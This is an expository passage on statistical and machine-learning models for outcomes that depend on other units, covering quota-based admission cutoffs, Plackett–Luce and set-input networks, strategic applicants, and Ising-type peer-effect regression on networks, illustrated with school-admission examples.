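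The rule is the obstacle for programmes that select by audition or by their own assessment, so the site shows no forecast for them. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reports that in the tool's first season, families saw incorrect odds for two popular Manhattan schools, Millennium and NYC Lab, because the tool had the wrong number of open seats. Officials corrected the error the night before applications were due. They extended the deadline to 9 December for everyone, and to 10 January for about 1,500 students who might have acted on the wrong odds.

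Guessing the pool is harder, even if the population of applicants never changes. If a simulator redraws last year's applicants at random, its cutoffs scatter around last year's cutoff. But last year's cutoff depended partly on chance, and next year's will too, so the gap between them has a standard deviation √2 times the simulated one. A student whom the simulator rates at 99% is 2.33 simulated standard deviations clear of the cutoff. That is only 1.64 standard deviations of the actual gap, so the true chance averages 95%. How far this applies to New York depends on how much variation the economists added to their runs.

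No published study seems to compare the tool's forecasts with the offers that followed. *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that about 68,000 eighth-graders applied in the previous round, 58% got their first choice, and 82% got one of their top three. These figures can't be used to check the forecasts, because they depend on which programmes students listed. Comparing lists from before and after the launch wouldn't isolate the tool's effect either, since the city also removed the limit of twelve choices that year.

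### Forecasting the cutoff

Under a single ranking, an applicant needs to know only the cutoff to tell whether they will get in. An analyst can forecast the cutoff from past cutoffs, without records of individual applicants. If T is next year's cutoff, an applicant with score s gets in with probability P(T ≤ s).

Suppose the last five cutoffs were 82, 85, 84, 88 and 86 marks. Their mean m is 85 and their standard deviation d is 2.24. If cutoffs are independent draws from one normal distribution, and K is the number of past cutoffs, then

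P(T ≤ s) = F( (s − m) / (d · √(1 + 1/K)) )

where F is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution and the square root allow for the fact that five cutoffs give only rough estimates of m and d. But the five numbers also look as if they might be rising, by about 1.1 marks a year. The choice between these readings matters a great deal:

| Applicant's mark | Normal curve, m and d taken as exact | Allowing for uncertainty in m and d | Allowing for a steady trend as well |
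|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 88 | 91% | 86% | 45% |
| 90 | 99% | 94% | 74% |

Five cutoffs are too few to tell whether the trend is real. An applicant with 90 marks would have been admitted in every year on record, but the forecast chance of admission is somewhere between 74% and 94%.

Information about demand can reduce uncertainty about the cutoff. If scores are percentiles, the cutoff is about 1 − q/n, where q is the number of places and n is the number of applicants. With 100 places and a forecast of 1,000 applicants, give or take 100, uncertainty about n contributes a standard deviation of about 0.010 to the cutoff. Chance in who applies contributes another 0.0095, for a combined standard deviation of 0.014. In a much larger programme, nearly all the uncertainty would come from demand.

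Families already use rough forecasts of this kind. NYC-SIFT's *Updated estimated cutoffs and offer prediction model* describes an unofficial New York website that estimates a range of cutoffs for each programme and shows it as a coloured bar, with the colours deliberately chosen to be cautious.

An applicant to several programmes also wants to know the chance of getting into at least one. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, calculate this for university applicants in Chile by multiplying the chances of missing each programme and subtracting the product from 1. For two programmes with a 50% chance at each, this gives 75%, which is correct if the two cutoffs vary independently. If they rise and fall together, for example because the whole cohort is strong, an applicant may clear both or neither, and the true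 chance can be as low as 50%. The calculation can therefore make a list of "safe" choices look safer than it is.

### Dividing one prize in proportion

A cutoff works poorly when there is only one place, because the cutoff is then a single rival's score. The conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to study how people choose among alternatives, models the contest directly. It divides the prize in proportion to weights, like the earlier model of clicks on articles, with wᵢ = exp(s(xᵢ)) for competitor i. Here s is a score computed from that competitor's features, and

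P(i wins) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of everyone in the pool)

The model can be pictured as giving each competitor an alarm clock that rings at a random time, after 1/wᵢ minutes on average. The competitor whose clock rings first wins. To fit the model, an analyst needs the winner and all the losers of each past contest, and picks the score function that gives the observed winners the highest joint probability. Anything that adds the same amount to every score in a pool, such as an easy exam, multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the win probabilities unchanged. The model therefore learns from comparisons within pools. A per-unit model would instead treat a high mark on an easy exam as evidence of a strong applicant.

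Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have weights of 6, 3 and 1. Their chances of winning are 60%, 30% and 10%. Now Dmitri joins with a weight of 5, and the total rises from 10 to 15:

| Competitor | Weight | One prize, without Dmitri | One prize, with Dmitri | Two prizes, without Dmitri | Two prizes, with Dmitri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 60% | 40% | 92% | 73% |
| Ben | 3 | 30% | 20% | 78% | 45% |
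| Carla | 1 | 10% | 7% | 29% | 16% |
| Dmitri | 5 | – | 33% | – | 66% |

Adding Dmitri to the pool lowers everyone else's chance of winning the single prize by a third. Ana is still exactly twice as likely to win as Ben, because the total cancels when her chance is divided by his. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The conditional logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when some rivals are closer substitutes than others. Suppose a department with one post is equally likely to hire a theorist or an experimentalist, and has one candidate of each kind with equal weights. If a second theorist with the same weight applies, the conditional logit gives each of the three a chance of one third. But if the department first picks the field and then the person, the experimentalist still has a half and the theorists have a quarter each, so the newcomer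 lowers only the other theorist's chance. Nested logit models handle this case by grouping similar competitors, but the analyst has to know the groups or find them in the data.

The conditional logit also can't represent a newcomer who improves someone else's chances, like the cellist whose arrival got a violinist a place in the earlier orchestra example. Every newcomer increases the total, which lowers everyone else's share.

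### Several prizes

The Plackett–Luce model, which takes its name from Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, fills several places by repeating the contest. It picks a winner, removes that person, and picks the next from those who remain. The probability that competitors 1, 2, …, q take the places in that order is

P(1, then 2, …, then q) = w₁/W × w₂/(W − w₁) × … × w_q/(W − w₁ − … − w_{q−1})

where W is the total weight of the pool. For Ana then Ben, it is 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. To get Ana's chance of one of two places, we add the probabilities of every order that includes her, which gives the 92% in the table.

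With two places, Ana's chance of getting one is 1.18 times Ben's without Dmitri and 1.63 times Ben's with him. The independence of irrelevant alternatives holds at each pick, but not for the overall chance of getting a place, because Ana was already close to certain of one and Dmitri reduces her chance by a smaller proportion than Ben's.

Admissions records usually show who got in, but not in what order the programme chose them. With 30 places, there are about 10³² possible orders, far too many to add up. The alarm clocks provide a shortcut. A group A fills the places if all its members' clocks ring before the first clock among the rejected. If R is the total weight of the rejected, then

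P(A gets in) = ∫ R · exp(−Rt) · ∏ (1 − exp(−wᵢt)) dt

where the product runs over the members of A and the integral over all times t from 0 upwards. For Ana and Ben, it gives 71%. A computer can evaluate this single integral quickly for any number of places.

If we multiply every score s by a large number, the strongest remaining competitor almost always wins each pick, and Plackett–Luce approaches the top-q model. With more moderate scores, the ranking is more random, which suits committees whose judgement varies. Plackett–Luce has the same basic restriction as the top-q model, because each competitor's weight depends on that competitor alone.

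### Networks that read a set

A more general model lets the network see everyone's features when it scores each applicant. The pool has no natural order, so the result must not depend on how the files are sorted. Deep Sets, which Manzil Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, achieves this with a sum:

f(x, X) = ρ( x, Σ φ(x′) ), where the sum runs over every x′ in X

The network φ turns each applicant into a list of numbers. The network ρ then makes each decision from the applicant's own features and the sum of these lists. Training fits both networks together.

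This can reproduce a quota. Suppose φ(x′) is a row of ones and zeros marking whether x′ scored above 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and so on. The sum then counts the applicants above each of these scores. If ρ accepts anyone with fewer than 100 people above them, the network applies the cutoff without being given it. With 1,000 applicants, about ten fall between neighbouring scores on the list, so ρ may still get a few borderline cases wrong. More closely spaced scores make the count finer. If φ also records each applicant's grade band or instrument, ρ can apply a different cutoff to each group, which no top-q model can do.

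Some versions average the lists instead of adding them, so that large pools don't produce huge numbers. But averaging removes the size of the pool, and with a fixed quota the cutoff depends on that size. A pool of 667 and a pool of 1,000 with the same spread of scores have the same average, but their cutoffs are 0.85 and 0.90. The analyst therefore has to supply the number of applicants and places separately.

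Attention, the operation at the centre of today's language models, gives each applicant a different summary of the rivals:

summary for i = Σ aᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = exp(g(xᵢ, xⱼ)) / Σ exp(g(xᵢ, xₖ))

Here g measures how relevant applicant j is to applicant i, and v holds the information to pass on. For a violinist, training could give the cellists large weights. The weights always add up to 1, so attention, like an average, doesn't reflect the size of the pool. If every applicant had an identical twin who also applied, all the summaries would stay the same, although half of the people who would have got in must now lose their places. Attention also compares every pair, which takes a million comparisons for 1,000 applicants and a hundred million for 10,000.

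Unlike these networks, a listwise ranking model may score each item separately. "Listwise" describes the training loss, which is computed over a whole ranked list, often from its Plackett–Luce probability. If the model scores items separately, its training accounts for competition between them, but it makes predictions like any other top-q model and so cannot represent the English and maths school or the orchestra. Rosenfeld and Xu mention learning to rank as a ready-made tool for problems with a quota, but only a ranker whose score for each item depends on the other items avoids this limit.

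Dong and colleagues trained only models that score applicants one at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a network that takes the whole pool as input would have recovered. In the invented Ed. Opt. programme, a network that had learned the rule exactly would avoid all 30 errors that the top-q model made when the mix of grades changed.

### Why the number of pools limits learning

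A network might not learn that rule, because three rules fit all 300 labels from the first year, when each grade band had 100 applicants and 30 places: accept lottery numbers below the year's cutoff in each band, accept the lowest 30% in each band, or accept the lowest 30 in each band. More applicants in the same pool wouldn't distinguish these rules, but a second pool with bands of different sizes would, because in a band of 150 the second rule accepts 45 people and the third accepts 30.

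Real data are noisier, so one more pool is rarely enough. Suppose an analyst wants to learn from past cutoffs how crowding affects a band. Near 100 applicants, each extra applicant lowers the lottery cutoff by about 0.003. Chance in the lottery also moves each cutoff, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If band sizes vary only by chance, the estimated effect of an extra applicant has a standard error of about 0.0023 after two pools, which is too large to show that crowding matters. After ten pools, the standard error is 0.0010.

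Pools a hundred times as large wouldn't help. Luck would move the cutoffs a tenth as much, but the bands' shares of the pool would also vary a tenth as much, and the analyst needs that variation to see the effect. The standard error would therefore be the same relative to the effect. More rows do help with the other half of the task, learning who ranks above whom within a pool.

A flexible model makes the shortage a bigger problem. A formula with nine features of the pool and a constant can fit ten past cutoffs perfectly, even if the cutoffs are random numbers. A network that computes its own summary of the pool is far more flexible.

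Combining data from many programmes can help if they use similar rules. The New York experiment's 199 programmes give 398 pools over two years, though all the pools from one year share the same cohort and grading policy.

An analyst can also make extra training pools from one. Dong and colleagues prove that quota rules with instability 1 are consistent, which means that removing rejected applicants never changes who gets in. From a pool of 1,000 with 100 places, an analyst can delete any of the 900 rejected applicants and know the correct labels for everyone left. Training on these smaller pools teaches a network to ignore applicants who don't affect the outcome. But the same 100 people get in every time, so the labels never show who would have been next in line.

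### When applicants see the forecast

All these methods assume that their forecasts don't change the pool, but applicants who see a forecast may apply elsewhere. NYC Public Schools says it doesn't know how its tool will affect families' decisions.

Larroucau and colleagues tested such effects in Chile, where one system matches applicants to programmes at most of the selective universities. During the 2022 admissions process, they built a personal web page for every student who applied in the first two days of a five-day window, and randomly assigned each student one version. All versions gave general information about the programmes on the student's list. Some also showed the past two years' cutoffs next to the student's own score. Others added alerts, for example when the student's estimated chance of admission to a programme was below 1%, or when the student risked getting into none of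 the programmes listed. About 29% of students opened their pages.

Students who saw only the past cutoffs changed their lists slightly more often, but did not get clearly better results. The alerts had a larger effect. Among students whose original list would have left them without a place, 2.8% of the comparison group got one after revising their list, and the alerts raised this by 1.2 percentage points. Larroucau and colleagues describe this as a 44% increase, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is. After they adjusted for testing several outcomes, the p-value was about 0.10, so this result alone would be modest evidence.

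Chile's education ministry introduced the information nationwide in 2023. Larroucau and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubled initially unplaced students' chance of admission. They had worried that students would crowd into the same programmes, and they attribute the success to spare places and varied preferences. The type of information may also matter, because news about which schools are good leads families to apply to the same ones, while personal forecasts lead students to apply to different places. New York's popular programmes have fewer spare seats, and in Chiang and colleagues' simulation, admission became less certain when many students followed the same advice.

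When places are scarce, publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a programme with 100 places attracts 1,000 applicants if it announces an expected cutoff of 0.90, with 40 more for each 0.01 below that and 40 fewer for each 0.01 above. If it announces 0.85, 1,200 people apply and the real cutoff is 0.917. If it announces 0.917 the next year, only 933 apply and the cutoff falls to 0.893. If it keeps announcing the previous year's cutoff, the next two are 0.903 and 0.899, approaching 0.90, the only forecast that stays correct after people respond to it. If applicants reacted three times as strongly, the cutoffs would swing more and more widely, from 0.94 to 0.82 to 0.95.

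### When applicants know the rule

Applicants can respond by changing their files as well as their lists. In Sahoo and Wager's model, an applicant has natural features Z, such as the test scores they would get without extra effort, and can raise them to x at a cost c. The applicant chooses x to maximise

−c(x − Z) + P(score clears last year's cutoff)

The model includes a probability because nobody controls an exam result exactly. Costs differ between people, since a wealthy student may find it easier to pay for tutoring. An equilibrium in this model is a cutoff that stays the same when people respond to it, like the 0.90 in the previous example.

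Earlier work on strategic applicants mostly left out the quota. When places are limited, everyone's extra effort can raise the cutoff and leave many applicants no better off. A college that uses past records to choose a scoring formula would be evaluating that formula on applicants who were responding to a different one.

Sahoo and Wager therefore look for the formula that gives the best results at the equilibrium it produces, for example the most months of enrolment among admitted students. They add small random changes to the scoring weights and cutoff that each applicant faces, then use regressions to estimate how the weights and cutoff affect the results. The changes average zero and barely disturb the equilibrium. The estimate becomes accurate as the number of applicants grows. They tested the method in simulations and on data from a national survey of American students that began in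 1988, with simulated responses to the admission criteria. To use the method, a college would have to vary its criteria slightly at random, which applicants might not accept.

When several colleges change their admission rules at once, applicants respond to all of them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) models this as a game between learners whose data depend on everyone's models. It proves that the models converge if each learner keeps retraining on the latest data and the data don't react too sharply to the models. Even then, a college may be able to do better with a different rule, because retraining ignores how changing the rule would change the applicants.

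Rosenfeld and Xu argue more broadly that standard methods for choosing the top k meet a quota but leave out how people act on the result and so affect one another's chances. They want learning algorithms to include these effects in their objective and to aim for social welfare, a weighted total of what people gain, instead of accuracy alone. They discuss keeping prediction and policy separate and combining them later, but answer that research on fairness began because that separation didn't work well enough.

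Their position paper has no experiment, but Munro's study of Chilean schools gives an idea of the possible gains. He estimates that choosing which families to inform, while accounting for the effect on the cutoffs, would raise low-income children's access to good schools by 1.8 percentage points, while informing everyone would raise it by 0.5 points.

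## Models in which units influence one another through a network

In many datasets, units depend on each other through links that the analyst can see. Friends pick up each other's habits, neighbouring houses sell at similar prices, and scientific papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Linked units tend to have similar labels, and one unit's label doesn't use up a place that another could have had. Models for such data add information about each unit's neighbours to an ordinary per-unit model.

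### Logistic regression with a peer term

Suppose the units are pupils, and a pupil's label is +1 if they apply to a selective programme and −1 if they don't. Ordinary logistic regression would use only a weighted sum of the pupil's own features, θ·x. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, study a version that also uses the neighbours' labels:

P(yᵢ = +1, given all other labels) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ·xᵢ + β · Σ Aᵢⱼyⱼ)))

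Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j (0 if there is no link), and β is the strength of the peer effect. A positive β makes each pupil more likely to decide as their friends do, and β = 0 gives ordinary logistic regression.

For example, suppose four pupils form a chain of friendships, Rosa–Sam–Tara–Umar. Each friendship has a weight of ½ and β is 1, so a pupil's score rises by 0.5 for each friend who applies and falls by 0.5 for each friend who doesn't. Rosa and Sam apply, and Tara and Umar don't.

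| Pupil | Own score (θ·x) | Friends' contribution | Chance of applying without the peer term | Chance given friends' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.5 | +0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| Sam | 0.2 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Tara | −0.3 | 0 | 35% | 35% |
| Umar | 0 | −0.5 | 50% | 27% |

If Sam hadn't applied, Rosa's chance would have been 50%.

### Why the likelihood is hard to compute

The usual way to estimate θ and β is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed labels most probable. We can't get that probability by multiplying the chances in the last column, because Rosa's chance depends on Sam's decision and Sam's depends on hers. The joint distribution that agrees with all four chances is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

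P(y) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ (θ·xᵢ)yᵢ + β · Σ Aᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ )

The last sum counts each pair once. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is a sum over every possible set of labels. With four pupils, there are 16 possible sets, Z is 27.2, and the observed decisions have a probability of 16.5%. With 300 pupils, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sets, and Z changes whenever θ or β does.

In the 1970s, Julian Besag proposed multiplying the individual chances anyway. The product, called the pseudo-likelihood, can be computed without Z. For the four pupils it is 0.88 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.73, or about 0.25. When each pupil's own score is a weighted sum of features, the logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood has no local maximum lower than the highest one, so a computer can find the best θ and β by repeatedly adjusting them to increase it.

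The pseudo-likelihood isn't a real probability, and it uses each friendship twice, once from each end. At β = 0 it equals the true likelihood, 14.1%. As β grows, the true likelihood peaks at a β of about 0.7 and then falls. But the pseudo-likelihood keeps rising, because Rosa and Umar each agree with their only friend, while Sam's two friends cancel each other out, as do Tara's. Four pupils are too few for the method, which is justified by how it behaves in large networks.

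### Learning from a single network

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that one observation of a large network is enough. With n units, the pseudo-likelihood estimates of θ and β together are within a constant times 1/√n of the true values, with any chosen probability below 1, once n is large enough. Independent data give the same rate. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The analyst knows the link weights, so only β is missing.
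- The weights on any one unit's links add up to at most 1, which keeps the neighbours from drowning out the unit's own features.
- The squares of all the weights add up to at least a fixed fraction of n.
- The features, θ and β stay within fixed limits, and no feature is a combination of the others.

The condition on squares excludes networks in which influence is spread too thinly. If everyone has ten friends with a weight of 1/10 each, the squared weights add up to n/10, which satisfies the condition. If everyone is linked to everyone else with a weight of 1/n, they add up to about 1. The peer term is then almost the same number for every unit, so a single observation isn't enough to separate it from a constant in θ·x. Daskalakis and colleagues cite proofs that no method can reliably estimate both θ and β for some networks of this kind, however large the network is.

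One draw from a joint distribution can reveal its parameters. In *Learning Ising models from one or multiple samples*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2020) point out that a hundred independent observations of a small network are equivalent to one observation of a large network with a hundred unconnected parts. The analyst must know most of the network in advance, because one observation of n yes-or-no labels carries only n bits, while the number of possible links grows with n². Their method can handle several networks at once, such as Facebook and LinkedIn, when the links are known but the strength of each network's influence is not.

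Miles and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference in high-dimensional logistic regression under tensor network dependence*, isolate independent information by selecting units with no direct links between them, such as a set of pupils in which no two are friends. Given everyone else's decisions, the decisions in this set are independent, and the peer term is a known number added to each pupil's score. If none of the n pupils has more than Δ friends, such a set can contain at least n/(Δ + 1) pupils, so 10,000 pupils with at most ten friends each provide at least 909 conditionally independent decisions.

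### Denser networks, groups and many features

*Statistical Estimation from Dependent Data* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the condition on squares with a bound that weakens gradually as S, the sum of the squared weights, falls. The squared error is at most proportional to d · log n / S, where d is the number of features and n is the number of units. Suppose each of 10,000 people has k friends with weight 1/k, so that S is 10,000/k. With 10 friends each, S is 1,000, and with 100 friends each it is 100. In effect, S takes the place of the sample size. The paper proves that the dependence on 1/S is unavoidable in the worst case. The result doesn't require Dobrushin's condition, so the labels can depend strongly on one another.

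If the features are independent draws from a normal distribution, the analyst can estimate θ accurately even when the network is too dense for estimating β. The paper also covers models in which a neural network computes each unit's own score.

Influence can come from groups as well as pairs. *Logistic regression with peer-group effects via inference in higher-order Ising models* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas, 2020) adds products of several labels to the model. For four friends, the product of their labels is +1 if they all agree or split two against two, and −1 if one differs from the other three. A positive weight on this product makes that last case less likely. Under similar conditions, the error from one observation is proportional to √(d/n).

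In *High Dimensional Logistic Regression Under Network Dependence*, Mukherjee, Niu and colleagues (2021) add a lasso-style penalty to the pseudo-likelihood to handle many features of which only a few matter. Their estimates have an error proportional to √(log d / n) for d features and n units. The main result requires that the number of links per unit stays bounded. In simulations with 100 features, 5 of them relevant, they compared this method with penalised logistic regression that ignored the network. The two had similar sums of squared errors in the weights, but the sum of absolute errors was much larger without the peer term, which suggests that ignoring the network spread many small errors across the weights.

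Miles and Bhattacharya construct confidence intervals for such models. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true weight 94% to 99% of the time, while intervals that did not account for the network contained it only 14% to 27% of the time. The network may not be the only cause of this low coverage. On a grid of 1,600 units, the intervals that did not account for the network had 26% coverage with the weakest peer effect tested and 22% with one three times as strong, and the paper does not report a test with no peer effect.

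Most of this theory assumes that the recorded links are the real ones, although a survey that asks pupils to name their friends will miss some. *Linear regression with probabilistic networks for network-linked data* (2026) treats the recorded network as random, estimates the probability of each link, and computes the peer term from those probabilities.

### Accuracy with and without the peer term

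The 2021 paper by Dagan and colleagues includes a test on three collections of scientific papers, where citations are the links and the task is to predict each paper's subject. They used the same small neural network with and without a peer term and averaged over ten random splits, with 60% of the papers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing:

| Collection | Papers | Citation links | Accuracy without peer term | Accuracy with peer term |
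|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Adding one parameter removed about 40% of the errors on Cora. The gain on Pubmed was small, which Dagan and colleagues attribute to its text features already carrying some information about neighbouring papers. With only 20 training papers per subject, the peer term raised accuracy from 60% to 65.8% on Cora and from 60.2% to 60.9% on Citeseer, but did not raise it on Pubmed.

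### Why a good fit does not show influence

The peer term improves these predictions, but citing a genetics paper doesn't cause a paper to be about genetics. Researchers choose citations because of their paper's subject. A positive β means only that linked units agree more often than their features would predict.

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Similarly, friends may behave alike because they influence each other, because similar people become friends, or because they share surroundings such as a teacher. Manski named this the reflection problem.

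The problem remains even when the analyst has measured every relevant trait. Suppose a pupil's expected mark is their own ability score plus half the class's average mark. If the class's average ability is a, its average mark M satisfies M = a + M/2, so M = 2a, and each pupil's expected mark is their ability plus a. Now suppose that classmates' marks have no effect but their ability does, because able classmates ask better questions. The expected mark could again be the pupil's ability plus a. Both explanations give the same expected mark for every pupil in every class, so the analyst cannot tell which is correct, however much of this data they collect.

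The two explanations do predict different effects of a change. If tutoring raises the marks of half the class by 10 points without changing anyone's ability score, the class average rises by 5 points under the second explanation and by 10 under the first, where higher marks raise other marks.

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) works out when a linear model of this kind can be used to detect influence. It can't if every group has the same average traits, because average behaviour is then also the same in every group and can't be distinguished from the model's constant. It also can't if group membership determines every trait that matters. In other cases, the analyst must still know the groups in advance. If an analyst assumes that pupils are influenced by those with the same ability and ethnicity, the data will always fit that assumption, because the average behaviour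 of people with identical recorded traits is already the best prediction for each of them.

A network can help identify influence because friends' circles overlap but aren't identical. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, earlier work by Bramoullé and others shows that some patterns of links make influence identifiable in linear models. But the model still has to be right. If one teacher urged both Rosa and Sam to apply and the data don't record it, β will include the teacher's effect. That matters little for predicting applications under unchanged conditions, but it matters a lot if an office hopes that persuading Sam will also bring in Rosa.

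### Structured prediction

Structured prediction chooses the labels of all units together instead of one at a time. The Ising model can be used to score a complete set of labels, based on both the units' own scores and the links between them.

Suppose we don't know any of the four pupils' decisions. The most probable outcome is that all four apply, with a probability of 25%, but Tara's own probability of applying is only 44%. An analyst who wants the best chance of getting all four decisions right should therefore predict that she applies, while one who wants to make the fewest individual mistakes on average should predict that she doesn't.

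In a chain, a computer can find the best set of labels quickly by working along it and keeping only the best sequence ending in each possible label of the current unit. To label 20 words with 10 possible parts of speech, it makes about 1,900 comparisons instead of scoring 10²⁰ combinations. Networks with many loops generally have no comparably fast exact method, so programs compute approximate answers.

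### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network passes information along the links before it predicts anything. Each unit starts with a list of numbers hᵢ computed from its features. In each round, the network adds up the lists of the unit and its neighbours, multiplies the total by learned weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

new hᵢ = σ( W · (hᵢ + Σ hⱼ) ), where the sum runs over i's neighbours

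After two rounds, Rosa's list depends on Tara's features as well as Sam's. The set-input models for whole pools use a similar sum over every unit, not only the neighbours. Graph networks usually use the neighbours' features, while the peer term depends on their labels.

Dagan and colleagues compared their model with a 64-layer graph network, which scored 85.3% on Cora, 68.6% on Citeseer and 83.3% on Pubmed. Their much simpler model with a peer term matched the network on Cora and beat it on the other two. But they withheld the test papers' features from the network during training, and they acknowledge that its designers probably meant it to have them.

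### Known graphs and new graphs

That restriction matters because there are two tasks. In transductive learning, the analyst has the whole graph and fills in missing labels, for example when a library has classified most of its papers and wants to classify the rest. In inductive learning, the model must label units it did not see in training, which may form a new graph.

The peer term is most useful when some neighbours' labels are known. Rosa's chance of applying is 88% if we know that Sam applied and 50% if we know that he didn't. In a new school where nobody has decided yet, the model can only average over what Sam might do, which gives 74%. For large networks, a program can estimate such averages by Gibbs sampling. It starts with arbitrary labels, picks a unit at random, redraws that unit's label given its neighbours' current labels, and repeats the last two steps many thousands of times.

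Random splits of one citation network measure performance on the first task. They don't measure how well a model trained on one network would do on another, for the same reason that a random split of one admission pool is weak evidence of how a model would do on next year's pool.

In *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, Tai, Zou and Wang (2026) analyse how a model trained on a labelled graph transfers to an unlabelled one. They treat the training units as those visited by a random walk through the graph, and their bound on the error in the new graph grows with the walk's mixing time. In a second analysis, they use dependency graphs and again find that dependence between units loosens the bound.

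Tai and colleagues also show that message passing can create such dependence. Suppose the four pupils' features are independent. If we add each pupil's number to their friends' numbers once, Rosa's and Sam's totals have a correlation of 0.82, because two of the three numbers in Sam's total are also in Rosa's. Further rounds increase the dependence. A looser bound need not mean a larger error, but the network's accuracy on new graphs improved when Tai and colleagues changed its layers to keep the units' lists less alike.

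### Why a quota does not fit

Under a quota, any applicant can affect any other, so the network would need a link between every two applicants. An Ising model can represent a quota of q by subtracting λ(K − q)² from its exponent, where K is the number accepted and λ sets the size of the penalty for missing the quota. Expanding the square gives each pair of applicants a negative term that applies when both are accepted, so a pool of 1,000 needs 499,500 links. The model meets the quota exactly only as λ grows without limit, but the theorems for single networks assume a cap on the total weight on each unit.

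Shrinking every weight to 1/n satisfies the cap but not the condition on squares, so we can't estimate the strength of the competition from one year's records. The peer term then also depends on the share of applicants accepted rather than the number, so the model leaves places empty when the pool shrinks, as a fixed threshold does.

The pseudo-likelihood fails even if the model enforces the quota exactly. As in the earlier lottery, everyone else's results determine each applicant's result. Every factor in the product is therefore 1, whatever weights the model puts on grades or test scores, so the pseudo-likelihood is the same for every θ. Comparing an accepted applicant with a rejected one avoids this, because the probability that one got the place rather than the other still depends on θ.

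Competition also works through the cutoff, not through a sum of labels. If an applicant far below the cutoff withdraws, the sum in everyone's peer term changes, but under a single ranking nobody else's result does. Manski also counts the effect of total demand on each buyer through the price as a social effect, and cutoffs work much like prices.

Structured prediction can handle a quota by restricting which sets of labels are allowed. If exactly q units must be accepted and there are no links between units, the best set accepts the q units with the highest scores, which is the top-q model. Adding links can raise the score of combinations, such as a violinist together with a cellist, that a top-q model can't take into account.

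Network models and quotas can also describe different stages of the same process. The peer term represents how Sam's decision may affect whether Rosa applies. Once she has applied, her result depends on the cutoff, and a stranger with a high score can displace her as easily as Sam can.
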